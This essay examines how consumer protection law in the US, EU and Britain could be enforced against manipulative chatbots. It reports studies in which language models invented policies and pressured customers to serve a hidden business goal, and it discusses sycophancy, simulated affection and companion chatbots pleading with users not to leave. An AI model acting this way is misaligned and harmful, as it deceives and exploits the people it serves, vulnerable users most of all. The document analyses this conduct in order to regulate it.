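# Can consumer protection enforcement police manipulative behavior by chatbots?

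## Dark patterns, chatbots and the agencies that enforce consumer law

Consumer protection law forbids businesses from deceiving their customers or treating them unfairly, and public agencies enforce it. For more than a decade, those agencies have acted against dark patterns, which are designs that steer, deceive, pressure or manipulate people into choices that are often against their interests. Harry Brignull, a user interface designer, coined the term in 2010 for tricks on websites and apps. A chatbot, meaning a product that converses with users in text or speech generated by a language model, has few buttons or boxes to arrange, but its replies can also steer people. The agencies developed their methods for screens that look much the same to every user. Chatbot conversations are private and differ each time, so the same methods may not work.

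### From the screen to the conversation

Many agencies use the classification in *Dark commercial patterns* (2022), a report by the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries. The report sorts dark patterns into seven groups, including nagging and "sneaking", and traces them all to businesses' aims of getting more money, personal data or time from customers than they meant to give.

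Dark patterns are common in online shopping. A subscription takes one click to start but a phone call to cancel, which the OECD calls obstruction. A hotel site creates false urgency by warning that only one room remains when dozens are free. An airline's checkout page has the travel insurance box already ticked, so people who don't notice it pay for insurance. On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that deals with all three. According to Stanciuc's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the practices the proposal would ban in all circumstances include false low-stock claims and pre-ticked extras, and online cancellation would have to work in a few clicks. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on it.

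Each of the three has a counterpart in conversation. A company that uses a chatbot for customer service does not need to hide the cancel button if the chatbot falsely tells customers that their contract does not allow cancellation. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) measured how readily language models deceive customers in this way. The researchers cast eighteen models as customer-service agents in eight fields, including subscription cancellation, and gave each model a private business goal that favored the company, with no instruction to lie. Before each conversation they asked the model a neutral question about what the company owed the customer, and they scored only the cases where it answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made no false claim in any scored case. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, made one in slightly more than half,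 averaged across the eight fields. Of the false claims about subscriptions, 95% cited an invented policy and 90% put pressure on the customer, though these two figures also include runs in which the researchers had ordered the model to lie. The customer in every conversation was a program, so the experiment does not show whether people would believe the false claims.

False scarcity is easy to adapt to chatbots. A hotel website's warning that only one room is left is fixed text, which an inspector can compare with the hotel's bookings. A sales chatbot could reserve the same warning for a customer who has just typed "let me think about it", and tailor the wording to what that customer has said about the trip.

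The pre-ticked box works because people tend to leave a default alone. In a conversation, the default is often the answer itself. For example, a user might ask for a flight and get a draft booking that includes insurance. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) calls this sneaking, which means adding or changing something beyond what the user asked for without making the change noticeable. A single confident recommendation can also work as a default. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) put real shoppers' questions to popular chatbots and found a personal pick, such as "my pick would be", in 79% of the ChatGPT answers that recommended anything, compared with 7% for Google's Gemini. Such a pick is not in itself a dark pattern, but it would start to look like one if somebody had paid for it and the user could not tell. The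 audit did not test whether advertisers influenced the picks.

Some conversational patterns have no close equivalent on web pages. One is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Another is simulated affection, which matters most for companion chatbots, those offered as a friend, partner or confidant. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes "social dark patterns", in which humanlike manners and cuteness lead users to attribute care and intention to the product and invest emotionally in it. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) adapts website classifications into eleven chatbot patterns, including flattery, simulated intimacy, simulated authority and favoritism toward brands. The list is broad and also covers opacity about training data, which a consumer agency would struggle to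 present as pressure on a customer.

### Persuasion, error and fraud

Every seller tries to persuade, and most persuasion is lawful. The OECD's *Summary of Roundtable on Dark Commercial Patterns Online* offers one way to draw the line, describing dark patterns as leading people into decisions they would not have made if fully informed and able to choose an alternative. By that standard, a chatbot uses a dark pattern if it invents a shortage of coats, but not if it recommends a warmer coat to someone moving to Norway.

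The test is harder to apply when everything the chatbot says is true. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026) objects that the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, bars "manipulation" in terms broad enough to catch truthful but especially persuasive offers that regulators think people should decline. The same objection would apply to the Digital Fairness Act, which would extend similar wording to every trader with an online interface, as the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. The objection has some force for chatbots, since much of their purpose is to offer patient arguments fitted to the listener. An agency has a stronger case when it can point to a falsehood, a concealed interest or an obstacle.

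Language models sometimes produce fluent false statements, known as hallucinations, that benefit nobody. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025), on US law against unfair and deceptive practices, treats these too as possible deception, because a false answer can mislead a reasonable customer whatever caused it. An error can therefore break the law without being manipulation. One way to tell the two apart is to ask the model a neutral question, as in the customer-service experiment. If it states the refund rule correctly when nothing is at stake, a lack of information is unlikely to explain why it gets the rule wrong with a customer. Another way is to check whom the mistakes favor. Simple mistakes about refunds should sometimes favor the customer, so a chatbot whose mistakes nearly always favor the company deserves a closer look, although lopsided training material could produce the same result.

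Chatbots can manipulate users without anyone meaning harm. Poonsiriwong and colleagues note that manipulative replies can come from a company's decision to optimize for engagement or sales, or can emerge from training and personalization without anyone intending them. The OECD made a similar point about website designers, who often bear no malice.

For consumer agencies, the problem of chatbot manipulation concerns what a company's own product says to its users. Swindlers also use chatbots to write or talk to their victims, but that is fraud by an outsider with a new tool, and the obvious target for enforcement is the swindler.

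### The enforcers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main federal enforcer of consumer law in the United States. It investigates and sues companies over unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy. State attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, enforce their own states' consumer laws. They can sue without waiting for the FTC and often do so in groups.

National authorities, rather than a single EU agency, enforce consumer law in the EU and coordinate cross-border cases under the Consumer Protection Cooperation Regulation, as The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (2026) explains. The Commission's November 2026 package would let it investigate the largest cases directly and fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to EUbusiness' *New EU rules on consumer fairness to protect consumers online* (2026).

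A 2024 act gave Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) the power to enforce consumer law directly, including against dark patterns. *Mind the nudge*, by the law firm Ashurst, lists scarcity and urgency claims among the CMA's particular interests.

Two international networks connect these bodies. The International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN) brings together consumer authorities from more than 70 countries, and the Global Privacy Enforcement Network (GPEN) has more than 80 privacy authorities as members, by the FTC's count. Both share information and organize sweeps, in which members check many traders in a short period using a common checklist, but neither network can impose fines.

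### How a chatbot produces a reply

Suppose a user types "Should I keep my subscription?" The company's software puts that question into a longer text before passing it to the language model.

The text sent to the model begins with the system prompt, the standing instructions that the company writes and usually hides from the user. The company might use it to ask for a friendly tone, or to have the model mention the annual plan whenever cost comes up. If the product has a memory feature, the software adds notes from earlier conversations, such as that the user lives alone and worries about money. Next comes the conversation so far, which the software sends again at every turn because the model retains nothing between messages. Many products also insert web search results. The user's new question comes last.

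The model uses all this to calculate how likely each word or piece of a word in its vocabulary is to come next. The software then draws one at random, with likelier words coming up more often, adds it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. After "I think you should", for instance, "keep" might have a probability of 60% and "cancel" 15%. Each later word depends on the words already drawn, so one early draw can reverse the reply's advice.

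The last ingredient is the model version, the particular trained model and settings that answered on a given date. A company can replace it overnight with no visible change to the product, and outsiders may not learn which version they are talking to. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used ChatGPT without logging in, the site did not show which model was answering. They asked the chatbot, which gave a name they could not verify.

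Their audit also shows that answers to the same question vary widely. They submitted 117 shopping questions three times each, using a fresh browser with no account or history so that stored memory played no part. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared about 18% of all the products they named between them, roughly what two lists of five would show if they had one or two products in common. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the count treated "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, and because search results could have shifted a little in the couple of hours that typically separated the repeats. Even so, a shopper who asked twice would have seen mostly different products.

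### Four difficulties for an investigator

An investigator who wants to prove what a chatbot tells people runs into trouble at each of these steps.

Anyone, including a rival firm, a journalist or an official, can open a suspect checkout page, but a chat is private. It exists on the user's device and in the company's chat log, which stores the conversation and its technical details. Outside the company, the user is usually the only witness, and users often miss manipulation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues asked 150 people to plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to use dark patterns, and to flag manipulative replies. Four of the five groups had a warning tool, yet 80% of all participants flagged none of the planted replies.

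A chatbot's behavior is also personalized, because the model responds to the user's own words and perhaps to months of notes about that user. An official testing it with a new account supplies neither, and may see no manipulation. Websites vary too, since companies run A/B tests, which show users different versions at random and compare what they do. But a website usually has a limited number of versions, each built by somebody at the company, while a chatbot generates replies that no employee wrote.

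Because a chatbot's output is partly random, the same prompt, history and model can produce different replies. An investigator's failure to reproduce a reply therefore proves little, and a company can claim that any single screenshot shows a fluke.

A chatbot can also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update after the chatbot began to validate harmful and delusional statements from users, so anyone who tested for that behavior afterward was testing a different product. Repeated testing can at least record such changes. *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) built a fixed set of legal tasks from court opinions and shows that rerunning such a set reveals changes in a chatbot's behavior over time.

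### A reply and a rate

An investigator may be unable to get a chatbot to repeat a particular reply, but can measure how often it gives that kind of reply by prompting it many times and counting.

In the shopping audit, ChatGPT's wording and product choices varied, and nobody could have predicted from one answer which phone the next would favor. But ChatGPT fairly consistently presented a choice as a personal pick. It did so in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, and for about four in five questions, the three repeats either all included a personal pick or all omitted one.

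The rate of manipulative behavior can vary widely with the conditions under which it is measured. The 79% figure comes from short questions about physical products, sent from the Netherlands by logged-out users in 2026. In the customer-service experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash made false claims in about 9% of scored cases when it had only a business incentive and faced a distrustful customer. When the instructions told it to deny the claim and invent a reason, the figure was 87.5%. Both runs used the same model but different system prompts, which the company controls and the customer never sees. An agency that measures a rate from outside, without seeing the system prompt, learns how the product behaves but very little about why.

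The rate at which a chatbot uses a tactic in tests also does not establish what it told any one person. If a customer says that a chatbot talked her out of cancelling in March, and testers find the same tactic in a third of conversations in June, her account becomes more believable, provided the company has not changed the model in between. Only the log of her conversation can confirm it, but that log cannot show whether thousands of other customers were treated the same way or her case was unusual.

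## What each law requires an agency to prove

A woman who pays for a companion chatbot types that she is going to bed. It replies, "Already? I get so lonely when you leave. Please stay a bit longer." She stays for another forty minutes. Whether a consumer agency could act on that reply depends on the law it uses, because each law requires the agency to prove different facts, called elements. The general consumer laws of the United States, the EU and Britain rarely require an agency to prove that the company meant to manipulate her. The harder elements are what the reply was likely to do to her and whether the law counts that effect as harm or as a decision.

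### Deception and unfairness in the United States

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", and the FTC treats deception and unfairness as separate charges.

To prove deception, the FTC must show that a statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. The misleading point must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people choose or do about a product. The FTC has used this test since its 1983 policy statement. It does not have to show that the company intended to mislead anybody, or that anybody believed the claim or lost money.

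The bedtime reply contains one factual claim, that the chatbot gets lonely. The company would probably argue that no reasonable adult takes this literally, especially if the app has told her that she is talking to software. Under the 1983 statement, when a practice targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. This standard helps the FTC only partly, because people who pay for a simulated partner may be readier than others to believe in its feelings, but they also know that they bought a simulation. The charge would be much easier to prove if the chatbot said "If you cancel, I'll be erased tonight" while the company kept accounts for a year. An investigator could check that claim against the company's data retention policy, and it bears directly on her decision to keep paying.

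An agency can prove a practice unfair without proving that the company said anything false. Under the test Congress added to the FTC Act in 1994, the practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits to consumers or competition must not outweigh that injury. The injury usually involves money or health, according to the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, and emotional effects alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair. A small loss to each of many people can be substantial, so an agency could add up the subscription months that people paid for because of the pleading, or document lost sleep and its effects on health. One user's forty minutes would be almost no evidence of substantial injury. The company would also argue that she could have closed the app, and the FTC would have to show that the pleading made leaving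 harder than it looks.

Section 5 of the FTC Act sets no minimum number of victims. But the FTC may bring a case only if it believes that doing so serves the public interest, and a single chatbot reply to one person would rarely meet that standard.

Most states have consumer statutes modeled on Section 5, but the differences can matter. California's unfair competition law covers any business act that is unlawful under another statute, so state officials can use it to enforce laws that don't specify an enforcer. New York's general consumer statute covered only deception until February 2026, when an amendment let the attorney general charge unfair and abusive conduct too. Abusive conduct includes taking unreasonable advantage of a person's reasonable reliance on a company to act in her interests. That element fits companion chatbots better than anything in the federal test because companies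 sell them as friends who care about the user.

### Misleading and aggressive practices in the EU

The EU's main consumer law against manipulation is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, which each member state has written into its own law. It forbids misleading practices, which include false statements, true statements presented deceptively and the omission of important facts. It also forbids aggressive practices, which use harassment, coercion or undue influence to significantly impair a consumer's freedom of choice. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power over a consumer to pressure her in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision.

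For both kinds of practice, the authority must show that the conduct was likely to cause the average consumer to take a transactional decision that they would not otherwise have taken. The directive defines this as a decision about buying, paying for, keeping or disposing of a product, or about exercising a contractual right over it. A general clause covers other conduct that is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behavior and that falls below professional diligence, the standard of care and good faith that consumers may expect from a trader. The directive also blacklists some practices as unfair in all circumstances, and for these the authority need not show any effect on decisions.

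Authorities do not have to prove intent, negligence or actual loss, and a single instance can be enough. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that one wrong answer to one customer could be a misleading practice. The customer wanted to cancel his contract with UPC, a Hungarian cable company, and asked which period his bill covered. UPC gave him the wrong date, so he paid both UPC and his new provider for a while. The court held that it did not matter that UPC had made an honest mistake, or that he could have found the right date himself.

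A chatbot's false answer about a refund is much like UPC's mistake, because both are private replies to one customer's question. An authority could therefore prove a breach with a single reliable chat log. It would still want to measure how often the chatbot gives such answers, because the EU's cross-border enforcement rules apply to infringements that harm, or are likely to harm, consumers' collective interests.

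The bedtime reply fits the ban on aggressive practices better than the ban on misleading ones. The authority would have to argue that the company holds a position of power over the user, perhaps because she depends on the chatbot and has told it her fears. Courts have mostly dealt with more ordinary kinds of power, such as a creditor's over a debtor. Persistence also counts. Heuking (2026), a German law firm, describes a February 2025 judgment by a Bamberg court on how a seller promoted ticket insurance during the ordering process. The court found the combination of loaded framing, repeated prompting and a misleadingly labeled refusal button unlawful, but highlighting the offer in color was not enough on its own. By analogy, a chatbot that makes three escalating pleas may break the law even if a single wistful goodnight would not.

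The blacklist prohibits a trader from explicitly telling a consumer that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless she buys the product. A companion chatbot that says it will be shut down if she cancels makes much the same appeal to guilt. But the prohibition covers only a trader's job or livelihood, and because the blacklist is exhaustive, an authority cannot extend it by analogy.

Staying up to chat also may not be a transactional decision. The directive's definition does not mention using a product. The Commission's 2021 guidance adds the decision to continue using a service, for example by scrolling on, but guidance does not bind courts. An authority would have a stronger case if a user tried to cancel her subscription and gave up after the chatbot pleaded with her to stay.

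### Britain's 2024 act

The unfair trading rules in Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 took effect in April 2025. They keep most of the EU structure, prohibiting misleading actions, misleading omissions and aggressive practices, requiring professional diligence, and blacklisting specific practices. Civil enforcement does not require proof of intent or of actual loss by a particular customer. Under the earlier British regulations, the Court of Appeal accepted in 2013 that a single incident could be a commercial practice. However, the CMA can use its own enforcement powers only if the infringement harms the collective interests of consumers, so it too needs evidence of harm beyond one conversation.

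For chatbots, the most useful difference in the British act is that people can be vulnerable because of their circumstances, as well as their age, health or credulity. If the woman in the example had turned to the chatbot after her husband died, and the company could have foreseen that bereaved people would do so, the CMA could ask how the plea would affect an average bereaved user.

### The average consumer and a message written for one person

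The average consumer is a legal standard, originally developed by the EU's Court of Justice, for judging how people are likely to react to a practice. The court describes this consumer as reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. In a 2024 case about the Italian lender Compass Banca, it accepted that cognitive biases can still affect such a person's decisions. Authorities instead consider the average member of a particular group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behavior, the group is clearly identifiable and especially vulnerable, and the trader could reasonably foresee the effect. Under the 2005 directive, the vulnerability must come from age, credulity, or mental or physical infirmity.

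Judging a message by how a typical reader would respond works well for an advertisement or a checkout page, because everyone sees roughly the same thing. A companion chatbot's plea to keep talking reaches one person, who may have spent weeks telling it about her divorce and her fear of being left. An average adult would put the phone down, so a judge who applies this test would clear the company even though the plea would work on the user who received it. The test can also count unfairly against a company, since a line that looks cruel to a stranger may be part of a story that the user asked for and enjoys.

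One remedy is to narrow the group, for example to adults who have told a companion chatbot that they are lonely. The company would struggle to argue that their reaction was unforeseeable when its software inserts notes about their loneliness into every conversation. But if the agency narrows the group to one person, there is no average member, and the company has no general standard to design for.

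DSA Observatory (2026), a research project on EU platform law, collects proposals that would shift attention from the user to the company. They would treat exploiting "digital asymmetry" or "digital vulnerability" as a breach of professional diligence in itself. Digital asymmetry is the advantage a company has because it designs the system and holds data about the user. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a technology trade association, objected to this kind of change before the Commission published its proposal, arguing that redefining the average consumer would create vague standards and upset settled principles. That concern is fair for an online shop that knows nothing about a visitor's mood, but it carries less weight for a product that asks how the user feels and stores the answer.

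An agency can ease the problem under existing law by defining the practice as a pattern of behavior rather than a single message. If it charges the company over one sentence, the court must decide how an average person would have taken a message generated for a particular user. If it instead charges the company with running a chatbot that regularly pleads with people who try to leave, the court can consider the practice's likely effect on a large audience. The agency then needs evidence from many conversations to prove that the chatbot does this regularly.

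### The AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques

The EU's AI Act covers far more than consumer sales. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions are met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. And that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

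The article covers systems that distort behavior even if that was not their objective, and the act's preamble explains that the company need not have intended the harm. But the article also uses the word "purposefully", and it is unclear how an authority would show purpose in a technique that the model picked up in training and nobody at the company designed. A system prompt with the instruction "do not let users leave" would show that purpose.

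Significant harm is harder to prove. The woman's loss of forty minutes falls far short. If the pleading continued every night for months, and she withdrew from friends or lost her job, an authority would have a real argument, since the preamble recognizes that harm can accumulate over time. Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, but it also requires that significant harm occur or be reasonably likely. Neither ban requires more than one victim.

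Roeingh (2026) observes in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* that lawmakers did not design Article 5(1) with people's relationships with chatbots in mind. Most consumer agencies would also have little reason to start with it. Its threshold is higher than the directive's, and the authorities that each member state designates under the AI Act enforce it. Those authorities may not include the consumer agency.

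### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the proposal's explanatory memorandum, the general clause, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist would carry over, so the elements described above would remain and the proposal would add to them. If adopted, the regulation would apply twelve months after entering into force. *Digitalregeln* (Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues, 2026), a collection of expert reactions, mentions a timetable that has it fully binding by 2030 at the latest.

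Two changes concern the elements themselves. Article 3(3) would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*). The woman's forty minutes would then count even though she spent no money. Article 5(3) would recognize that personal circumstances can make people vulnerable, but its wording covers only a misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". A recent bereavement might qualify, but an ordinary lonely evening probably would not. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at the campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi), stresses in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that exhaustion, money worries or loneliness can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure.

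#### Is a conversation an online interface?

Article 10 would forbid traders from designing, organizing or operating online interfaces in a way likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. The Digital Services Act, which has a similar rule, defines an online interface as any software, including websites and apps. By that definition, a chatbot app is an interface, as are its buttons, notifications and memory settings.

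A chatbot's replies are a harder case. A company could argue that they are content passing through the interface, like the text of an email. The agency's best answer is that a company "operates" its interface manipulatively when it instructs its chatbot to plead with users who say goodbye. It also seems odd to treat guilt-inducing words differently on a button than in a chat message. If the model began to plead without instruction, the agency would have to argue that leaving the behavior in place also counts as operating the interface manipulatively. Parliament and the member states could remove the doubt by stating in the definition that generated replies count.

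Article 10 also refers to a new blacklist of ten digital practices. Domínguez de Olazábal's examples include sending fake notifications, making it deliberately complicated to refuse, and repeatedly trying to make people reverse their decisions. If the ban on repeated attempts covers conversation, a chatbot that asks three times whether the user really has to go could violate it, but one that asks only once would not. The agency would not have to prove that the repeated requests had any effect on the user.

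The provisions on AI agents address purchases that software makes for consumers. Christoph Busch, a law professor quoted by Busch and colleagues, welcomes them as a way to keep consumers in control. They would matter if a chatbot bought a flight for a user, but they do little about a chatbot that begs a user not to end the conversation.

#### The off switch

Article 17 deals with addictive design and covers autoplay, endless scrolling, streaks that reward daily use and certain interactions with AI. A leaked draft described the AI category as systems that use simulated relationships to prolong interaction, according to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. The Digital Fairness Act and the proposed KIDS Act, a law on children's safety online, would be the first EU laws to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions, according to *From Buzzword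 to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026).

For the most part, companies would have to let users switch such features off. Article 29, on circumvention, would ban any conduct that undermines compliance with the act's digital chapter, including through interface design. A companion that pleads with a user who wants to turn off its clingy behavior would be an obvious target for enforcement. A breach of the digital chapter would also automatically count as an unfair practice under Article 5(4)(c), according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, so an agency would not have to argue the general test again.

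Domínguez de Olazábal objects that an off switch leaves users to protect themselves from features that companies designed and tested to hold their attention. The Commission considered turning such features off by default for everyone, but rejected the idea partly because it might disrupt business models. Yet among people who supported EU action on addictive design in the Commission's consultation, 58% wanted the features to be opt-in. A company might also cite the switch as a defense when an agency accuses it of manipulation. Domínguez de Olazábal wants the text to rule out that defense, which seems wise for companion chatbots because their most attached users are the least likely to look for the switch.

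#### Other criticisms

Industry's main complaint about the new EU rules is that they are unnecessary. DIGITALEUROPE maintains that existing consumer, data protection and digital law already addresses manipulative design and false urgency. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that dark patterns are often illegal today, but points out that they have spread anyway because authorities must prove unfairness case by case through complex legal assessments. This argument for a blacklist is even stronger for chatbots, because it is much harder to show how a private conversation affects an average person.

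Sibony and colleagues call the act's title a misnomer, since the act would also govern unfair selling offline. They welcome the Commission's power to update the blacklist without new legislation, but think it is too narrow because it covers only the blacklist's part on digital practices. The Commission could add an entry on chatbots that beg users not to leave, but could not adapt the older entry about a trader's livelihood. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog expects a dispute over whether the Commission should be able to create outright bans at all, since the EU treaties reserve the essential elements of a law for the legislature.

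In *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist*, a critique on the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, Meineck (2026) calls Article 10 ambitious but says its value will depend on enforcement. Meineck also finds the protection of vulnerable adults inconsistent. For example, the proposal would restrict personalized prices for them but ban the sale of loot boxes (paid random rewards in games) only to minors. Even the pricing rule applies only if the trader knows with reasonable certainty that the customer is vulnerable, and the trader has no duty to gather more data to find out. Companion chatbot providers would often meet this knowledge condition more easily than shops do, because users tell the chatbots about their illnesses and losses.

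### Fixed duties in companion chatbot laws

Some lawmakers have instead required companies to take specific steps. Under California's SB 243, in effect since 1 January 2026, the operator of a companion chatbot must make clear that it is artificial if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, including referrals to crisis services, and publish details of it. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. The law doesn't cover bots used only for customer service.

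New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, also requires a safety procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must tell users of all ages that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The attorney general enforces the law. SB 243 instead lets people injured by a violation sue, so California officials would probably have to rely on the state's unfair competition law.

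Anyone with an account can check in an afternoon whether a three-hour notice appears. The tester does not need to know what the company intended or how an average consumer would react, and a screen recording is good evidence. These checks have limits, because California's break reminder depends on what the operator knows about the user's age, and a published suicide-prevention procedure may not work as described when a user needs it.

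EU law already imposes some simple duties of this kind. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, companies cannot make a chatbot their only contact channel and must provide details such as a postal address and telephone number. But EU consumers have no general right to reach a human, so a company can follow these rules and still leave a customer to dispute a refund with software.

A company can fulfill fixed duties and still manipulate people. In the bedtime example, the chatbot could display "I am an AI" at nine o'clock and beg the woman to stay at ten without violating either state's companion law. SB 243 nearly covered the begging. Early versions would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from offering unpredictable rewards or encouraging more engagement, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

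Newer texts try to list manipulative techniques. Washington State's House Bill 2225 of 2026 requires operators to try to keep certain techniques away from minors, including simulated distress, guilt or abandonment when a user wants to leave. That describes the bedtime reply almost exactly, but the bill does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so agencies cannot use it in December 2026. The European Commission's KIDS Act, proposed in September 2026, is broader. It would require companions and general chatbots that minors can use to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company could test for a harm that may emerge only over time. An agency would face the same questions, whereas under the Washington text it would mostly need to test how the chatbot responds to repeated goodbyes.

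### Elements and evidence for the bedtime reply

| Law | What the agency must show | Intent, harm and number of instances | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, deception | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a material point | No intent or actual harm; one act can suffice, but the case must serve the public interest | The replies, proof that the claim is false, and signs that users take it seriously |
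| FTC Act, unfairness | Substantial injury that users cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh | No intent; actual or likely injury; no fixed number, though small losses must add up | Money spent or health effects across many users, and data on how pleading affects leaving |
| EU directive, misleading or aggressive practice | Deception or undue pressure likely to change the average consumer's transactional decision; for aggression, also significantly impaired choice | No intent or actual loss; one instance can suffice | The chat log, what the company knew about the user, and the likely effect on staying or cancelling |
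| EU directive, blacklist | Conduct that matches an entry | No intent, loss or effect on decisions; one instance can suffice | The exact words; ordinary pleading matches no current entry |
| Britain's 2024 act | Largely the same categories as the EU directive | No intent in civil cases; the CMA must show harm to consumers' collective interests | The same evidence, plus signs that the conduct is widespread |
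| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A manipulative technique that impairs informed decisions and leads to significant harm | Aim or effect suffices, though "purposefully" leaves room for dispute; harm must be actual or reasonably likely; one person can suffice | System prompt and training records, and evidence of serious harm, probably over months |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed), Article 10 and its blacklist | An interface likely to manipulate consumers, or a listed practice such as repeated attempts to reverse a decision | Likely effect under the general ban; none for a listed practice | Repeated goodbyes with the replies recorded, and a ruling or amendment that replies belong to the interface |
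| California and New York companion laws | A missing notice or safety procedure | No intent; a private claimant in California must show injury | A recorded session and the published procedure; the plea itself breaks neither law |

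## Finding suspect conduct with complaints, sweeps and automated scans

An agency must choose a company to investigate before it can gather evidence for any of these charges. For websites and apps, leads come from complaints, sweeps and software that scans pages in bulk.

### Complaints

Someone who finds an unwanted charge on a bank statement often reports it. The FTC pools these reports in a database called Consumer Sentinel, which other law enforcers can search. If a hundred people describe the same missing cancel button, the agency has a company's name, a description of the design and a hundred possible witnesses. But it still doesn't know how common the problem is, because people who complain are not typical customers.

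Agencies already receive complaints about chatbots. FTC records that Wired obtained in 2025 include about 200 complaints that mention ChatGPT. Most concern ordinary problems such as cancelling a subscription, but a handful describe delusions or paranoia that the complainants blamed on the chatbot. A 2023 study by Verena Traubinger and others, cited in *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), found several dark patterns in chatbots by going through users' complaints.

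Complaints only work if the user notices something. A hidden fee eventually shows up on a statement, but a user whom a chatbot has flattered into a bad decision gets no similar notice. Participants in the trip-planning study by Poonsiriwong and colleagues flagged only 4% of the sycophantic replies, compared with 14% of replies in which the chatbot implied human feelings or experiences. They followed the chatbot's recommendation 77% of the time when it used sycophancy, more than for any other tactic in the experiment.

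An agency that relies on complaints will therefore hear mostly about billing and pleas crude enough to annoy people. It will hear little about flattery, so a lack of complaints about a companion chatbot is weak evidence that it is harmless. Relatives may notice more than users, but usually only after something has gone wrong and they have read the conversation.

Agencies could make the complaints they receive more useful by changing the complaint form. It could ask for the full conversation, which many chatbots let users export, along with the date, the subscription plan and whether the memory feature was on. A screenshot of one reply leaves out what the user typed before it. With the whole exchange, an investigator can try to reproduce the reply, and in the EU a single reliable log may be enough to prove a breach.

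An agency could also offer a detector to volunteers who agree to donate the conversations it flags. The warning tool that Poonsiriwong and colleagues built, for example, uses a freely downloadable model and works separately from the chatbot it monitors. With a similar tool, the agency would see replies that the volunteers had overlooked. It would have to allow for the detector's mistakes and for the possibility that volunteers may not be typical of users.

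### How a sweep runs

In a sweep, officials look for problems instead of waiting for reports. The Global Privacy Enforcement Network's *GPEN Sweep 2024* (2024) describes one. Canada's privacy commissioner coordinated it and, with the other participants, wrote instructions and a questionnaire based on the OECD's classification of dark patterns. Each of the 26 participating authorities chose which websites and apps to examine, often in an industry that was already one of its priorities. In the week of 29 January 2024, officials acted as ordinary users and tried to change their privacy settings, find the privacy policy, log out and delete an account. They recorded the results on the questionnaire, including how many clicks it took to reach the delete option and whether the site had already selected the less private setting.

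Officials examined 899 websites and 111 apps, though some authorities may have checked the same ones, and found at least one dark pattern on 97%. That figure depends heavily on one question, about privacy policies. Officials counted a policy as a dark pattern if it was longer than 3,000 words or used technical and confusing language, and 89% of policies met that description. The network acknowledges that legal requirements can make policies long and complicated. Other patterns were less common, with obstruction in 39% of interactions and nagging in 14%. On 55% of the websites and apps, officials could not find a way to delete their account, and 29% used emotional language to discourage them from deleting it.

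ICPEN, the consumer protection network, ran its own sweep at the same time, in which officials from 27 authorities in 26 countries checked 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. According to the FTC (2024), they found at least one possible dark pattern on nearly 76% of them and more than one on nearly 67%. The most common patterns were hiding or delaying important information and presenting choices in a way that favored the business.

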